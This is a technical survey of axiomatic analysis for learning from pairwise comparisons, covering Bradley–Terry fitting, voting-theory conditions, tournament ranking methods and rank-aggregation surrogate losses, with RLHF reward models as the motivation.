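# Axiomatic analysis of learning from pairwise comparisons before RLHF

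## Comparison data, utility models and the conditions they are tested against

A pairwise comparison is a record that one of two items came out ahead, such as the winner of a chess game, the brand a shopper chose, or the answer a reader preferred. Statisticians use these records to rank the items or give each one a numerical score. The axiomatic analysis of that step takes its approach from voting theory. A researcher states a condition that a sensible method should meet, for instance that an extra win never harms the winner, and then proves whether a given method always meets it.

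In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The fitting procedure is much older than RLHF. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one version in 1927, and by 2020 researchers in social choice, the study of collective decisions, had proved which of several standard voting conditions the procedure satisfies and which it violates.

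### Counts and utilities

An alternative is anything that can be compared, such as a player, a candidate, a patient profile, a moral outcome or a model response. Comparison data give the number of times x beat y, written #{x≻y}, for each ordered pair of alternatives x and y. If a and b were compared ten times and a won six, then #{a≻b} = 6 and #{b≻a} = 4. Data are balanced if every pair was compared equally often. The counts don't record who made each comparison, and much of the later argument depends on this missing information.

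A random utility model accounts for the counts by giving each alternative x a hidden number, its utility βx. In the version that Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse, a person who faces x and y perceives each utility with some random error and picks whichever looks larger at that moment. The same person may therefore answer the same question differently on another day. The probability of each answer depends only on the gap between the two utilities:

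Pr(x≻y) = F(βx − βy)

F is an increasing S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, with F(d) + F(−d) = 1, so two alternatives of equal utility each win half the time. The distribution of the errors determines F. Normal errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which F is the normal distribution function. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the Bradley–Terry model, in which F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)). With the usual scaling, an alternative whose utility is higher by 1 has an 84 per cent chance of winning in the first model and 73 per cent in the second.

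In the oldest statistical model of voting, from 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet assumed that every voter judges every pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than one half. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, object that this ignores strength of preference, since p is the same whether the two alternatives are close or far apart. Utility models account for it because an alternative's chance of winning rises with its utility advantage over the other.

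### Fitting as the minimising of a loss

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of utilities that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the search for it into the minimising of a loss:

loss(β) = − Σ #{x≻y} log F(βx − βy)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the winner's utility minus the loser's. A comparison adds 0.13 if the winner's utility is higher by 2, 0.69 if the utilities are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's utility is lower by 2. The fit minimizes the total, so it is a compromise when comparisons conflict.

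The loss depends only on differences between utilities, so adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change it, and one utility can be fixed at zero. The loss may have no minimum at finite utilities. If a never lost, raising βa always lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without bound. Noothigattu and colleagues show that a finite estimate exists exactly when, within each group of alternatives linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from any member to any other. The estimate is unique, up to the common shift, if the comparisons link all the alternatives and F is strictly log-concave (its logarithm curves downward throughout), as it is in both models.

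### The axiomatic method

A low loss shows that the utilities fit the data well under the assumed model. If that model is wrong, a low loss does not guarantee a sound ranking, and Noothigattu and colleagues offer axioms for checking the ranking in that case.

Conditions are needed because there are so many possible rules. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight combinations of votes, and a rule can assign either option or a tie to each combination, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the practice of taking a whole class of rules and asking which of them satisfy stated conditions. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, an early success of this approach, shows that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters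 alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to added support. Arrow's own theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, no way of combining rankings meets all five of a set of conditions that each look mild.

One dataset is enough to show that a rule can violate a condition, whereas showing that it always meets the condition takes a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example for plurality with runoff, the French presidential system, in which the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round. Of 17 voters, six rank the candidates A, B, C; five rank them C, A, B; four B, C, A; and two B, A, C. A and B reach the runoff, and A wins by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A up to first place, B drops out and C beats A in the runoff by 9 to 8, so A loses because it gained support.

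Such a failure does not by itself show that the rule should be rejected. Grossi (2021) remarks in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that some axioms are more intuitive than others and that none is beyond question.

### Four conditions

In Arrow's version of Pareto efficiency, a condition from economics, the group strictly prefers x to y if every individual does. Pooled counts do not record individuals' preferences, so the version for comparison data instead requires that a not rank below b if a beat b more often than it lost to b and also did better than b against every other alternative.

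The runoff system violates monotonicity. For comparison data, a strong form of monotonicity requires that adding comparisons in which a beats b never lowers a's utility, or raises b's, relative to that of any other alternative. Noothigattu and colleagues interpret this as an incentive to participate, since anyone who answers "a over b" knows that the answer can only move the utilities in the intended direction.

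The third condition, pairwise majority consistency (PMC), extends to the full ranking Condorcet's principle that an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote should come first. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, the method must return that ranking.

Separability requires that if a ranks above b on each of two datasets, it also ranks above b on the combined dataset. Other authors call this condition consistency or reinforcement. It goes back to Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) and a 1975 paper by the economist H. Peyton Young. Smith and Young both used it to single out the scoring rules, which award points for each position on a ballot.

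Maximum likelihood always satisfies a weaker condition than separability. If the same outcome is the most probable on each of two independent sets of votes, it is also the most probable on both together, because the probabilities multiply. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012; first presented in 2005) used this fact to show that certain voting rules cannot be maximum likelihood estimators for independent, identically distributed votes. Separability requires the two datasets to agree only about a and b. They may differ on everything else, including the sizes of the utility gaps, in which case the multiplication argument no longer applies.

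Separability and PMC are also in tension. For ranked ballots, separability leads to scoring rules, and no scoring rule satisfies PMC, so a method that fails one condition may do so because it satisfies the other.

### Majority cycles

PMC applies only when some ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, and such a ranking may not exist. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) gives an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Majorities can form a cycle like this even when every voter ranks the alternatives consistently. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so PMC requires nothing. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) calls the condition "vacuously true" in this case. Even if a fourth alternative beats all three members of the cycle, PMC does not require a method to rank it first.

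Utilities also cannot reproduce a cycle, because no numbers satisfy βa > βb > βc > βa. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the broader result that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood, the property that makes fitting easy, can express intransitive preferences.

How often cycles arise is unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters ranking five candidates produce a cycle 21.5 per cent of the time if all rankings are equally likely. The most thorough study of real elections it reports found that cycles have typically not occurred, although election records seldom cover every pair of candidates.

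### Three rules and one example

Three voting rules recur as reference points. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's rival Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks alternatives by their total pairwise support over all opponents. Copeland's rule ignores the size of each victory and ranks alternatives by the number of opponents they beat minus the number they lose to. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual comparisons, which is also the most probable ranking under Condorcet's model with a single p. On the 60-voter cycle, Borda ranks the alternatives b, a, c; Copeland ties all three; and Kemeny ranks them b, c, a.

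They can differ without any cycle, for example with three alternatives and ten comparisons for each pair, where a beats b 6–4, a beats c 6–4, and b beats c 9–1.

| | Wins over a | Wins over b | Wins over c | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| b | 4 | – | 9 | 13 |
| c | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

The majority verdicts form the ranking a, b, c. Copeland returns this ranking, and so does Kemeny, since 21 of the 30 comparisons agree with it and only 19 agree with b, a, c. Borda ranks by the last column and puts b first. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as Borda, as it always does on balanced data. With βa set to 0, the estimates are about 0.15 for b and −1.03 for c. To match the 6–4 result between a and b exactly, a would have to be 0.41 above b, and to match 9–1, b would have to be 2.20 above c. That would put a 2.60 above c, but the 6–4 result between a and c requires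 a gap of 0.41. No set of scores can match all three results exactly, and the best fit puts b slightly above a despite a's 6–4 majority.

One argument for the ranking a, b, c is that a beats each of the others one against one. Another is that c does not affect the order of a and b. If c is removed from the data, b loses its lead and a is ahead by six wins to four. Condorcet made this objection to Borda's method with an example of 81 voters. They prefer Peter to Paul by 41 to 40, but Borda's points put Paul ahead by 109 to 101 because of how each man fares against a third, Jack. Condorcet wrote that Borda's method relies on "irrelevant factors".

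One argument for the order b, a, c is that b lost narrowly to a but beat c by a wide margin, and a rule that counts only who won each pairing ignores those margins. The mathematician Donald Saari has a subtler argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most persuasive one against always electing the majority's candidate. He argues that any perfect cycles in the data should cancel out, because every alternative in them stands in the same position as every other. The example with ten comparisons per pair contains three such cycles. Removing them takes away three wins of a over b, three of b over c and three of c over a, so each alternative has three fewer wins and three fewer losses. After that, b beats a by 4–3 and c by 6–1, and a beats c by 6–1, so the majority order becomes b, a, c. A defender of Condorcet can answer that the nine discarded comparisons were real choices,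 and that six of them agreed with the majority.

### One truth or many preferences

The better order depends partly on where the counts came from. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish two views of voting. In the first, some alternatives really are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of their quality. In the second, preferences are people's own, and voting aims for a good compromise. Young calls the first view rationalist and the second relativist.

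Suppose the 30 comparisons came from one person, who answered each question ten times, not always consistently. There is then a true preference to estimate, and a 6–4 split is weak evidence about it. Young calculates that if 100 judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, split 55 to 45, that vote is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if the minority is. By the same arithmetic, a 6–4 split favours a over b by a factor of only 2.25. A lopsided result on another pair can reasonably outweigh that, so a breach of PMC need not be an error. The most probable ranking still depends on the noise model, since Condorcet's model, with a single p for every pair, gives a, b, c and Bradley–Terry gives b, a, c. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, adds that Condorcet was wrong to think the majority's choice is always the most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes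 gives a better estimate. Under this reading, the axioms are a safeguard on an estimator whose main justification is statistical.

Ten people with fixed opinions, none of them mistaken, can produce exactly the same table. Suppose six rank the alternatives a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. A method that puts b first overrules the six who prefer a, though one argument for it is that four people rank a last and nobody ranks b last. More data will not settle whether a or b should come first, since there is no hidden fact to discover, so the method has to be justified by conditions like the four above. Fitting one model to the pooled comparisons of many people applies a model built for the first situation to the second. Noothigattu and colleagues call the assumption that a single model can capture a group a "leap of faith", and they consider axiomatic analysis especially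 important once someone has made it.

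## Rating players in tournaments: the first axioms for paired comparisons

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley–Terry model in 1952 for experiments in which each judge compares only some of the items. Ernst Zermelo had reached the same model in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Counting wins is an obvious way to rank players when every pair meets equally often, but many competitions do not pair players so evenly. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2018) gives the example of Andre Agassi, who played Boris Becker 14 times and never played Björn Borg. When pairings are uneven, a player's win total depends partly on the schedule, and much of the early axiomatic work on paired comparisons concerns how a ranking should allow for that.

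### Unbeaten players

Zermelo rated players by maximum likelihood, which gives finite ratings only if a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. This condition, called strong connectedness, already appears in his paper, and Lester Ford's *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons* (1957) is a standard reference for it.

The condition is necessary because the loss has no minimum if the players split into an upper and a lower group and nobody in the lower group ever beat anybody in the upper one. Raising every upper rating by the same amount leaves the gaps inside each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more probable, so the loss keeps falling. If no such split exists, the ratings cannot drift apart without limit, because at least one player below any growing gap has beaten one above it. As the gap grew without bound, the probability of that upset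 would shrink to zero and the loss would grow without bound.

The simplest violation is an unbeaten player, who alone forms an upper group. This matters little in a round-robin, where everyone plays everyone, because the groups have a natural order and a separate fit can rank the players within each group. Csató (2014), in *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking*, traces this extension to Zermelo. With an incomplete schedule, the groups may have no natural order. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014), in *Paired comparisons analysis*, credit an example to Pavel Chebotarev, a specialist in preference aggregation. Ten players are numbered so that each has beaten everyone with a higher number, and an eleventh has played only once, beating player 10. Players 1 and 11 both have perfect records, and the likelihood does not rank either above the other, although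 player 1 has beaten nine opponents and player 11 only the weakest of them.

### Actual wins and expected wins

When the estimate exists, it has a simple description. Suppose a's utility rises slightly. Each win of a over j then lowers the loss at the rate 1 − F(βa − βj), and each defeat by j raises it at the rate F(βa − βj). At the minimum the two effects cancel:

Σ #{a≻j} (1 − F(βa − βj)) = Σ #{j≻a} F(βa − βj)

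The sums run over a's opponents j. Write m(a,j) for the number of matches between a and j, and move the F terms to one side:

Σ #{a≻j} = Σ m(a,j) F(βa − βj)

The left side is the number of matches a won, and the right side is a's expected number of wins given the fitted utilities and a's schedule. Maximum likelihood makes the two equal for every player.

Zermelo turned this equation into a method of calculation. With strengths πa = e^(βa), the chance that a beats j is πa/(πa + πj), so the equation becomes

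πa = (wins of a) / Σ m(a,j)/(πa + πj)

One puts trial strengths into the right side, gets new ones from the left, and repeats until they converge. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a faster iteration of the same kind. The time per round grows only with the number of comparisons, whereas Newton's method, the usual alternative, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of players.

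On balanced data, the win equation implies that the fit ranks players by their total wins, which is the Borda order. Suppose βa > βb. Then a has a higher chance than b of beating any third player, and a better than even chance of beating b. Since both play the same number of matches against each opponent, a's expected wins exceed b's, and by the win equation a's actual wins do too. Zermelo proved this ranking result in his 1929 paper, as González-Díaz and colleagues note. The same argument shows that the fit ranks any two players by wins if they have met the same opponents equally often, even if the rest of the schedule is unbalanced.

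In the earlier example, a beats b 6–4, a beats c 6–4 and b beats c 9–1. Under the fitted utilities, a is expected to win 4.6 times against b and 7.4 times against c, which adds up to a's actual total of 12, although a won six against each. The fit matches every player's total but none of the individual results, so a's majority over b has no special weight, and those six wins count only as part of a's total.

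The equality with Borda can fail when the schedule is unequal. Without the ten matches between a and c, a has won 6 of 10, b has won 13 of 20, and c has won 1 of 10, so b leads on total wins and on the share of matches won, by 65 per cent to 60. The Bradley–Terry fit still ranks a first. Only two pairings remain, so the fit can match both results exactly, and a's 6–4 win over b decides their order. Half of b's matches were against c, and the fit gives less credit for those easy wins.

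### Rubinstein's case for counting wins

In *Ranking the Participants in a Tournament* (1980), the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what justifies ranking players by their number of wins. He showed that, for tournaments in which every pair meets once and no match ends in a draw, this is the only method that meets three conditions. The ranking must not depend on the players' names. If player *a* ranks at least as high as player *b*, changing one of *a*'s losses to a win must put *a* strictly above *b*. And the order of *a* and *b* must not depend on matches in which neither of them plays.

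Roughly, the condition on other players' matches makes the comparison of a and b depend only on their own records, the condition on names means that it doesn't matter whom they beat, and responsiveness makes more wins better than fewer.

Later writers call Rubinstein's condition on other players' matches independence of irrelevant matches. It is much weaker than Condorcet's demand that c should have no influence on the order of a and b. Rubinstein's condition allows matches of a or b against c to affect that order, and excludes only the influence of matches between two other players, such as c and d. It therefore restricts nothing when there are fewer than four players. The Bradley–Terry ranking satisfies the condition on balanced data, where it is the ranking by wins, but a result between c and d can still change the size of the gap between the ratings of a and b.

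Rubinstein's result does not cover unequal schedules. Csató (2016), *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, lists several characterisations of ranking by wins, all of which assume round-robin data or something narrower. Csató points to Swiss-system chess, where every player has the same number of games but not the same opponents, so someone who meets weaker opponents can collect the same points more easily.

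### Self-consistency

Chebotarev and Elena Shamis proposed a condition for such cases, self-consistency, in 1997 and studied it further in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (1998), which also surveys more than forty earlier characterisations. The condition applies to two players, a and b, who have played the same number of matches. If their matches can be paired so that in every pair a's result is at least as good as b's, and a's opponent ranks at least as high as b's opponent, then a must rank at least as high as b. If any of these comparisons is strict, a must rank strictly higher. The condition is called self-consistency because it judges opponents' strength by the same ranking it tests.

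Counting wins fails this condition because it gives no extra credit for the same result against a stronger opponent. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies it. Suppose *a*'s results are at least as good as *b*'s, against opponents at least as strong, but the fit ranks *a* below *b*. Then in each pair of matches, *a* has the lower utility and faces an opponent at least as strong, so *a* has a smaller chance of winning. This means *a* has fewer expected wins than *b*, but at least as many actual wins. The win equation requires each player's expected wins to equal their actual wins, so the fit cannot rank *a* below *b*. The same reasoning rules out a tie when any of the comparisons is strict.

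Self-consistency also requires a method to pool the results of all rounds before scoring the players. Csató considers methods that instead score each round separately and then combine the scores. In his example, a beats d in round one, while b and c do not play. In round two, a draws with b, and c draws with d. Within each round b and c are in identical positions, so any such method that treats players and rounds alike must rank them equally. But self-consistency requires b to rank above c, because b drew with the stronger opponent.

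The condition is weak because it does not constrain the relative ranking of players with different numbers of matches, and it does not guarantee equal treatment. For example, if a drew with b, b with c, and c with d, ranking the players alphabetically satisfies the condition.

### Comparing the methods

González-Díaz and colleagues tested several established methods against a common list of properties (Csató counts 14). The methods include the Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood ranking, the share of matches won, and three others that take the strength of the opposition into account.

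Least squares gives each player a rating equal to the average rating of their opponents, plus the player's wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches they played. It works whenever the matches link all the players, even if someone is unbeaten.

The generalised row sum, which Chebotarev introduced in 1989, starts from wins minus losses and corrects for the ratings of the opponents. With s for wins minus losses, n players and at most m matches for any pair, the ratings x solve

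x(a) = (1 + εmn) s(a) + ε Σ m(a,j) (x(j) − x(a))

The parameter ε sets the size of the correction. As ε approaches zero, the method becomes a count of wins minus losses, and as ε grows, the ranking approaches that of least squares. González-Díaz and colleagues set ε to 1/(m(n − 2)), the largest value that Chebotarev considered reasonable. Csató (2014) argues in *Additive and multiplicative properties of scoring methods for preference aggregation* that with a fixed ε, duplicating all the data can change the ranking.

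In the fair bets method, the loser of each match pays the winner an amount equal to the loser's own rating. The ratings are set so that every player breaks even. A player therefore earns more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one, but loses the same amount against any opponent.

On the unequal schedule above, maximum likelihood and these three methods all rank player a first. On the original balanced data, least squares and the generalised row sum give the order b, a, c, as Bradley–Terry does, but fair bets rates a and b equally at 3 and c at 1. With these ratings, a pays 3 for each of eight defeats and receives 3 for each of six wins over b and 1 for each of six wins over c, so a pays and receives 24.

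In the same example, the fair bets method violates inversion, which González-Díaz and colleagues regard as its main weakness. Inversion requires that reversing every result reverses the ranking. If every win in the example becomes a defeat, the fair bets ratings of c, a and b are in the ratio 33 : 14 : 9. A method that satisfied inversion would have kept a and b level.

The table compares the methods on six of the conditions, using wins minus losses as the simple count. Some entries come from González-Díaz and colleagues, from Csató, and from Csató (2015), *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*; the rest follow from the definitions.

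| Condition | Wins minus losses | Maximum likelihood | Generalised row sum | Least squares | Fair bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by wins on balanced data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inversion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turning a defeat into a win never harms the winner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-consistency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant matches on any schedule | Yes | No | No | No | No |
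| Merging two datasets keeps an order they share | Yes | No | No | No | No |

González-Díaz and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood is among the best-performing methods, and that the less familiar generalised row sum also does well. An earlier version, *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), singled out maximum likelihood and a new method called recursive Buchholz. The new method, named after a tie-break rule in chess, turned out to be another form of least squares.

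Their verdict depends on the choice of properties. They consider it a merit for a method to rank by wins when the data are balanced, and in sport few people would object. Someone who sides with Condorcet would call the same property a defect, because it puts b above a in the example despite a's majority. Maximum likelihood does well on conditions suited to tournaments, but that doesn't show how it would do on conditions chosen for elections.

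### Why an extra win helps in the Bradley–Terry model

González-Díaz and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking responds in the right direction when a player's result improves. Noothigattu and colleagues later extended this property, called monotonicity, to other utility models. For Bradley–Terry, the strong form of monotonicity follows from the win equation.

Suppose we add one win of a over b and refit the model. A player's shift is the change in their utility, and T is the set of players with the largest shift. Assume a is not in T. No member of T has fallen in utility relative to any other player, so no member's expected number of wins on the old schedule has fallen.

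If b is in T, there is a contradiction. The extra match, which b has some chance of winning, raises b's expected number of wins, but the number of matches b actually won has not changed.

If b is not in T, every member of T has the same results and schedule as before. A match against anyone outside T would have raised a member's expected wins, so members of T can only have played each other. This contradicts the assumption that comparisons link all the players, so a must be in T, and no player gains more than a. The reverse argument, applied to the players with the smallest shift, shows that no player gains less than b.

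González-Díaz and colleagues use matrix algebra for least squares and fair bets. They reverse the result of one match, keeping the number of matches fixed, and show that no third player's rating rises relative to the new winner's or falls relative to the new loser's.

### Two impossibility theorems

In the table, no self-consistent method meets either of the last two conditions. Csató proves that on incomplete schedules no method can be both self-consistent and independent of irrelevant matches. His proof uses only four players and four matches: a–b, b–c, c–d and d–a. All are draws except c–d, which d wins.

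Both a and c played b and d. They had the same result against b, but a drew with d while c lost to d, so a must rank above c. By the same reasoning, d must rank above b, since both played a and c. Suppose b ranks at least as high as a. The order is then d, b, a, c, with b and a possibly tied. Both a and b drew all their matches, but a played b and d while b played a and c, so a faced stronger opponents and must rank above b. This contradicts the supposition, so a ranks above b. If c beats d instead, the same argument with the roles exchanged puts b above a. The order of a and b therefore depends on a match that neither of them played.

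The Bradley–Terry fit behaves this way. If each draw is replaced by a 5–5 split and the win by 9–1, a and b have both won 10 of 20, but the fit assigns utilities of about 0.22 to a and −0.22 to b. Reversing the result between c and d swaps these two utilities. The influence of that match seems reasonable here, because it is evidence about how good the opponents of a and b were. González-Díaz and colleagues, whom Csató quotes, call independence of irrelevant matches a property "one would rather not have" when players face different opponents. Csató also finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence of irrelevant matches.

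He offers a weaker form of independence that avoids the clash. It applies to a group of players if, for each outsider, all members of the group have played that outsider the same number of times. The order within the group must then not depend on matches among the outsiders. Least squares and the generalised row sum satisfy both this condition and self-consistency. In the four-player example, the weaker condition does not apply to a and b, because only b has played c.

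The second theorem, from Csató's 2018 paper, is that no self-consistent method satisfies order preservation, an axiom about combining the results of two tournaments. Order preservation limits separability to tournaments in which all players have played the same number of matches, and extends it to ties, so players who are level in both tournaments must stay level in the combined results.

In Csató's example, the first tournament consists of the same four pairings, all drawn, so all the players are level. In the second, a and b each lose to c and draw with d, so they are level again. In the combined results, each has three draws and one defeat, but b has met c twice and d once, while a has met d twice and c once. Since c has a better record than d, b had the harder schedule and must rank above a. If a had done very slightly better than b in both tournaments, the Bradley–Terry fit would put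 a ahead in each and b ahead overall. Csató describes such reversals as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in separate groups of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The Bradley–Terry fit is self-consistent, so it cannot be separable on arbitrary schedules.

Neither conflict arises when the data are balanced. Ranking players by wins is then self-consistent, does not depend on irrelevant matches, and preserves order when tournaments are merged. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same ranking in this case.

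## Rank aggregation in machine learning, 2001–2015: which losses recover the majority order

Machine-learning researchers mostly came to the majority condition through statistics. Suppose that x beats y with a fixed probability P(x,y) each time they meet. As comparisons accumulate, x's share of wins converges to this probability, and the majority verdict settles too. One can then ask whether a ranking method converges to the order of those majorities. A method that satisfies PMC does so whenever the majorities form a ranking, but the Bradley–Terry fit sometimes fails to. It puts b above a on the results 6–4, 6–4 and 9–1, and still does when every count is multiplied by 1,000, so more data won't correct the error.

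### Search engines as voters

In February 2001 there were at least 24 general-purpose web search engines. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) proposed merging the engines' results into a single list by treating each engine as a voter and each page as a candidate. Unlike most elections, this one has few voters and many candidates, and each engine returns only its top few hundred pages.

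Dwork and colleagues wanted the merged list to resist spam, meaning pages that a search engine ranks much higher than a typical user would. They therefore used the extended Condorcet criterion. If the alternatives can be split into two groups such that a majority prefers each member of the first to each member of the second, the criterion requires the method to rank all of the first group above all of the second.

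The criterion implies PMC because, if the majorities form a ranking, splitting the alternatives after first place, after second place and so on fixes the full order. The criterion also applies in some cases where majorities form a cycle. For example, an alternative that beats all three members of a cycle must come first.

The link with spam rests on the assumption that most engines order any two pages the same way most human evaluators would. A spam page that fewer than half of the engines rank too high then loses its pairwise votes against good pages and drops into the lower group. If most engines rank it too high, Dwork and colleagues accept that no way of combining the rankings will help. Engines that rely on similar signals may well make the same mistake, so the protection depends on how different the engines are.

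Kemeny's rule, which minimises the total number of pairwise disagreements with the voters, satisfies the criterion. But Dwork and colleagues prove that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with as few as four lists, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They therefore propose a weaker condition, local Kemeny optimality, which a ranking meets if no swap of two adjacent items reduces the number of disagreements.

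Local optimality is enough to guarantee the extended Condorcet criterion. Suppose a ranking places some member of the lower group above some member of the upper group. Then some lower-group member is directly above an upper-group member. A majority prefers the upper-group member, so swapping the two reduces the number of disagreements, and the ranking was not locally optimal.

Local Kemenisation turns any starting order into a locally optimal one. It works down the starting order, adding each alternative to the bottom of a new list and moving it up as long as a majority prefers it to the alternative directly above. This takes at most about n²/2 majority checks for n alternatives. Dwork and colleagues also show that finding some locally optimal ranking, not necessarily the one closest to the starting order, takes time that grows only as kn log n for k lists.

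In the 6–4, 6–4, 9–1 example, Borda gives the starting order b, a, c. Alternative b enters first, a enters below b and moves above it because a beats b, and c stays at the bottom. The result is the majority order a, b, c.

A locally optimal ranking isn't always the best overall. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, Borda again gives b, a, c, which has 86 disagreements with the voters. Local Kemenisation changes this to a, b, c, which has 80. Kemeny's ranking b, c, a has 76, but local Kemenisation doesn't reach it because no swap of neighbours in a, b, c reduces the disagreements.

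Dwork and colleagues also rank pages by how much time a random walker spends on each. In one version, a walker on page x picks a list and another page y at random, and moves to y if that list ranks y above x. In another, the walker moves only if a majority of the lists rank y above x. The first version depends on the size of each majority, as Borda does, and the second does not, like Copeland.

### Convex losses that converge to the wrong order

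Search engines also learn rankings from examples. A learning algorithm gives each result a score, and sorting the scores gives the order. The natural loss adds a penalty for each pair in the wrong order, but it is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever two scores cross. Algorithms instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that should lead to the same order. Common surrogates have the form

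Σ #{x≻y} φ(βx − βy)

where φ is convex and falls as the winner's lead grows. With φ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), this is the Bradley–Terry loss. The hinge loss uses φ(d) = max(0, 1 − d). A surrogate is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data also minimises the loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, show that consistency is too much to ask in general. If the majorities contain cycles, finding the order with the smallest penalty is NP-hard, so no surrogate that is easy to minimise can always succeed unless P = NP. They therefore turn to data where the right order is especially clear. Write m(x,y) for x's wins over y minus y's wins over x. Their low-noise condition requires that

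if m(x,y) > 0 and m(y,z) > 0, then m(x,z) ≥ m(x,y) + m(y,z)

Under this condition, majorities cannot form a cycle, and if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then the margin of A over C is at least the sum of those two margins. Even so, Duchi and colleagues prove that every convex surrogate of the form above can fail, given a mild condition on φ that every nonnegative φ satisfies.

Suppose a beats b 20–0, a beats c 70–30, and b beats c 4–0. The margins are 20, 40 and 4, and since 40 exceeds 20 + 4, the data are low-noise with majority order a, b, c, and their theorem covers them. The Bradley–Terry fit gives utilities of 0 for a, about −0.98 for c and −1.82 for b, so it ranks c above b even though b won every comparison between them. The hinge loss also fails to recover the majority order on these data.

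This happens because a convex loss penalizes an upset more as the gap grows. Since c beat a 30 times, placing c far below a would add a large penalty. But b lost all 20 of its comparisons with a, so no such penalty limits how far b can fall below a, and its four wins over c have too little effect on the total loss to make up for this. In a tournament, the result might even be defensible, because c did better than b against a common opponent. But multiplying all the counts by a thousand would turn the four wins into 4,000 without changing the fitted order.

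Duchi and colleagues also rule out a family of losses that demand a larger gap in score for stronger preferences. Their own proposal is a linear loss. Each comparison adds the loser's utility minus the winner's, and a separate penalty keeps the utilities from growing without limit. If the penalty is νβ²/2 for each alternative, the minimum is at

βx = (wins of x − losses of x) / ν

The new loss therefore ranks by wins minus losses, which is 60 for a, −16 for b and −44 for c in the example. Duchi and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent on acyclic data exactly when the majority winner of each pair also has the larger total. Their low-noise condition guarantees this.

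That condition is more restrictive than its name suggests. The Bradley–Terry model violates it when every pair is compared 100 times. Two alternatives whose utilities differ by 1 split their comparisons about 73–27, a margin of 46, and two whose utilities differ by 2 split them about 88–12, a margin of 76. The condition requires the second margin to be at least 92, twice the first. It suits numerical ratings better, because differences between ratings add up along a chain.

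Duchi and colleagues tested the losses on 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, weighting each pair of films by the difference in a user's ratings. With 20,000 training pairs, the average loss on unseen pairs was 0.465 for the linear method, 0.478 for the hinge loss and 0.479 for the logistic loss. With 160,000 pairs, the figures were 0.461, 0.474 and 0.474. The linear method's advantage was small, but it stayed at about 0.013 with eight times as much data. The theorem does not fully explain this advantage, because it allows any scores, while the experiment restricted them to a weighted sum of features such as a film's age and genre.

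### Which methods recover the majority order

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, examine whether several established methods converge to an optimal ranking as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that comparisons are independent random draws, and call a ranking optimal if it minimises pairwise disagreement with the underlying probabilities. When the majority preferences form a ranking, that ranking is the optimal one, so convergence to it is the large-sample version of PMC.

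They use conditions of increasing generality. The narrowest is that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Their low-noise condition, which is broader, requires that

if P(x,y) > 1/2, then Σ P(x,k) > Σ P(y,k)

where the sums run over all opponents k. In words, the majority winner of each pair must also have the larger row total. Despite the shared name, this is weaker than the condition of Duchi and colleagues, and corresponds to their exact test for the linear loss, with shares of wins in place of counts.

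Every utility model with an increasing F meets the row-total condition, because the majority winner of a pair also has a better chance than the loser against every third opponent. Statisticians call this property strong stochastic transitivity. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) describes it as often unrealistic and proposes an estimator that needs only weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that the pairwise majorities form a ranking.

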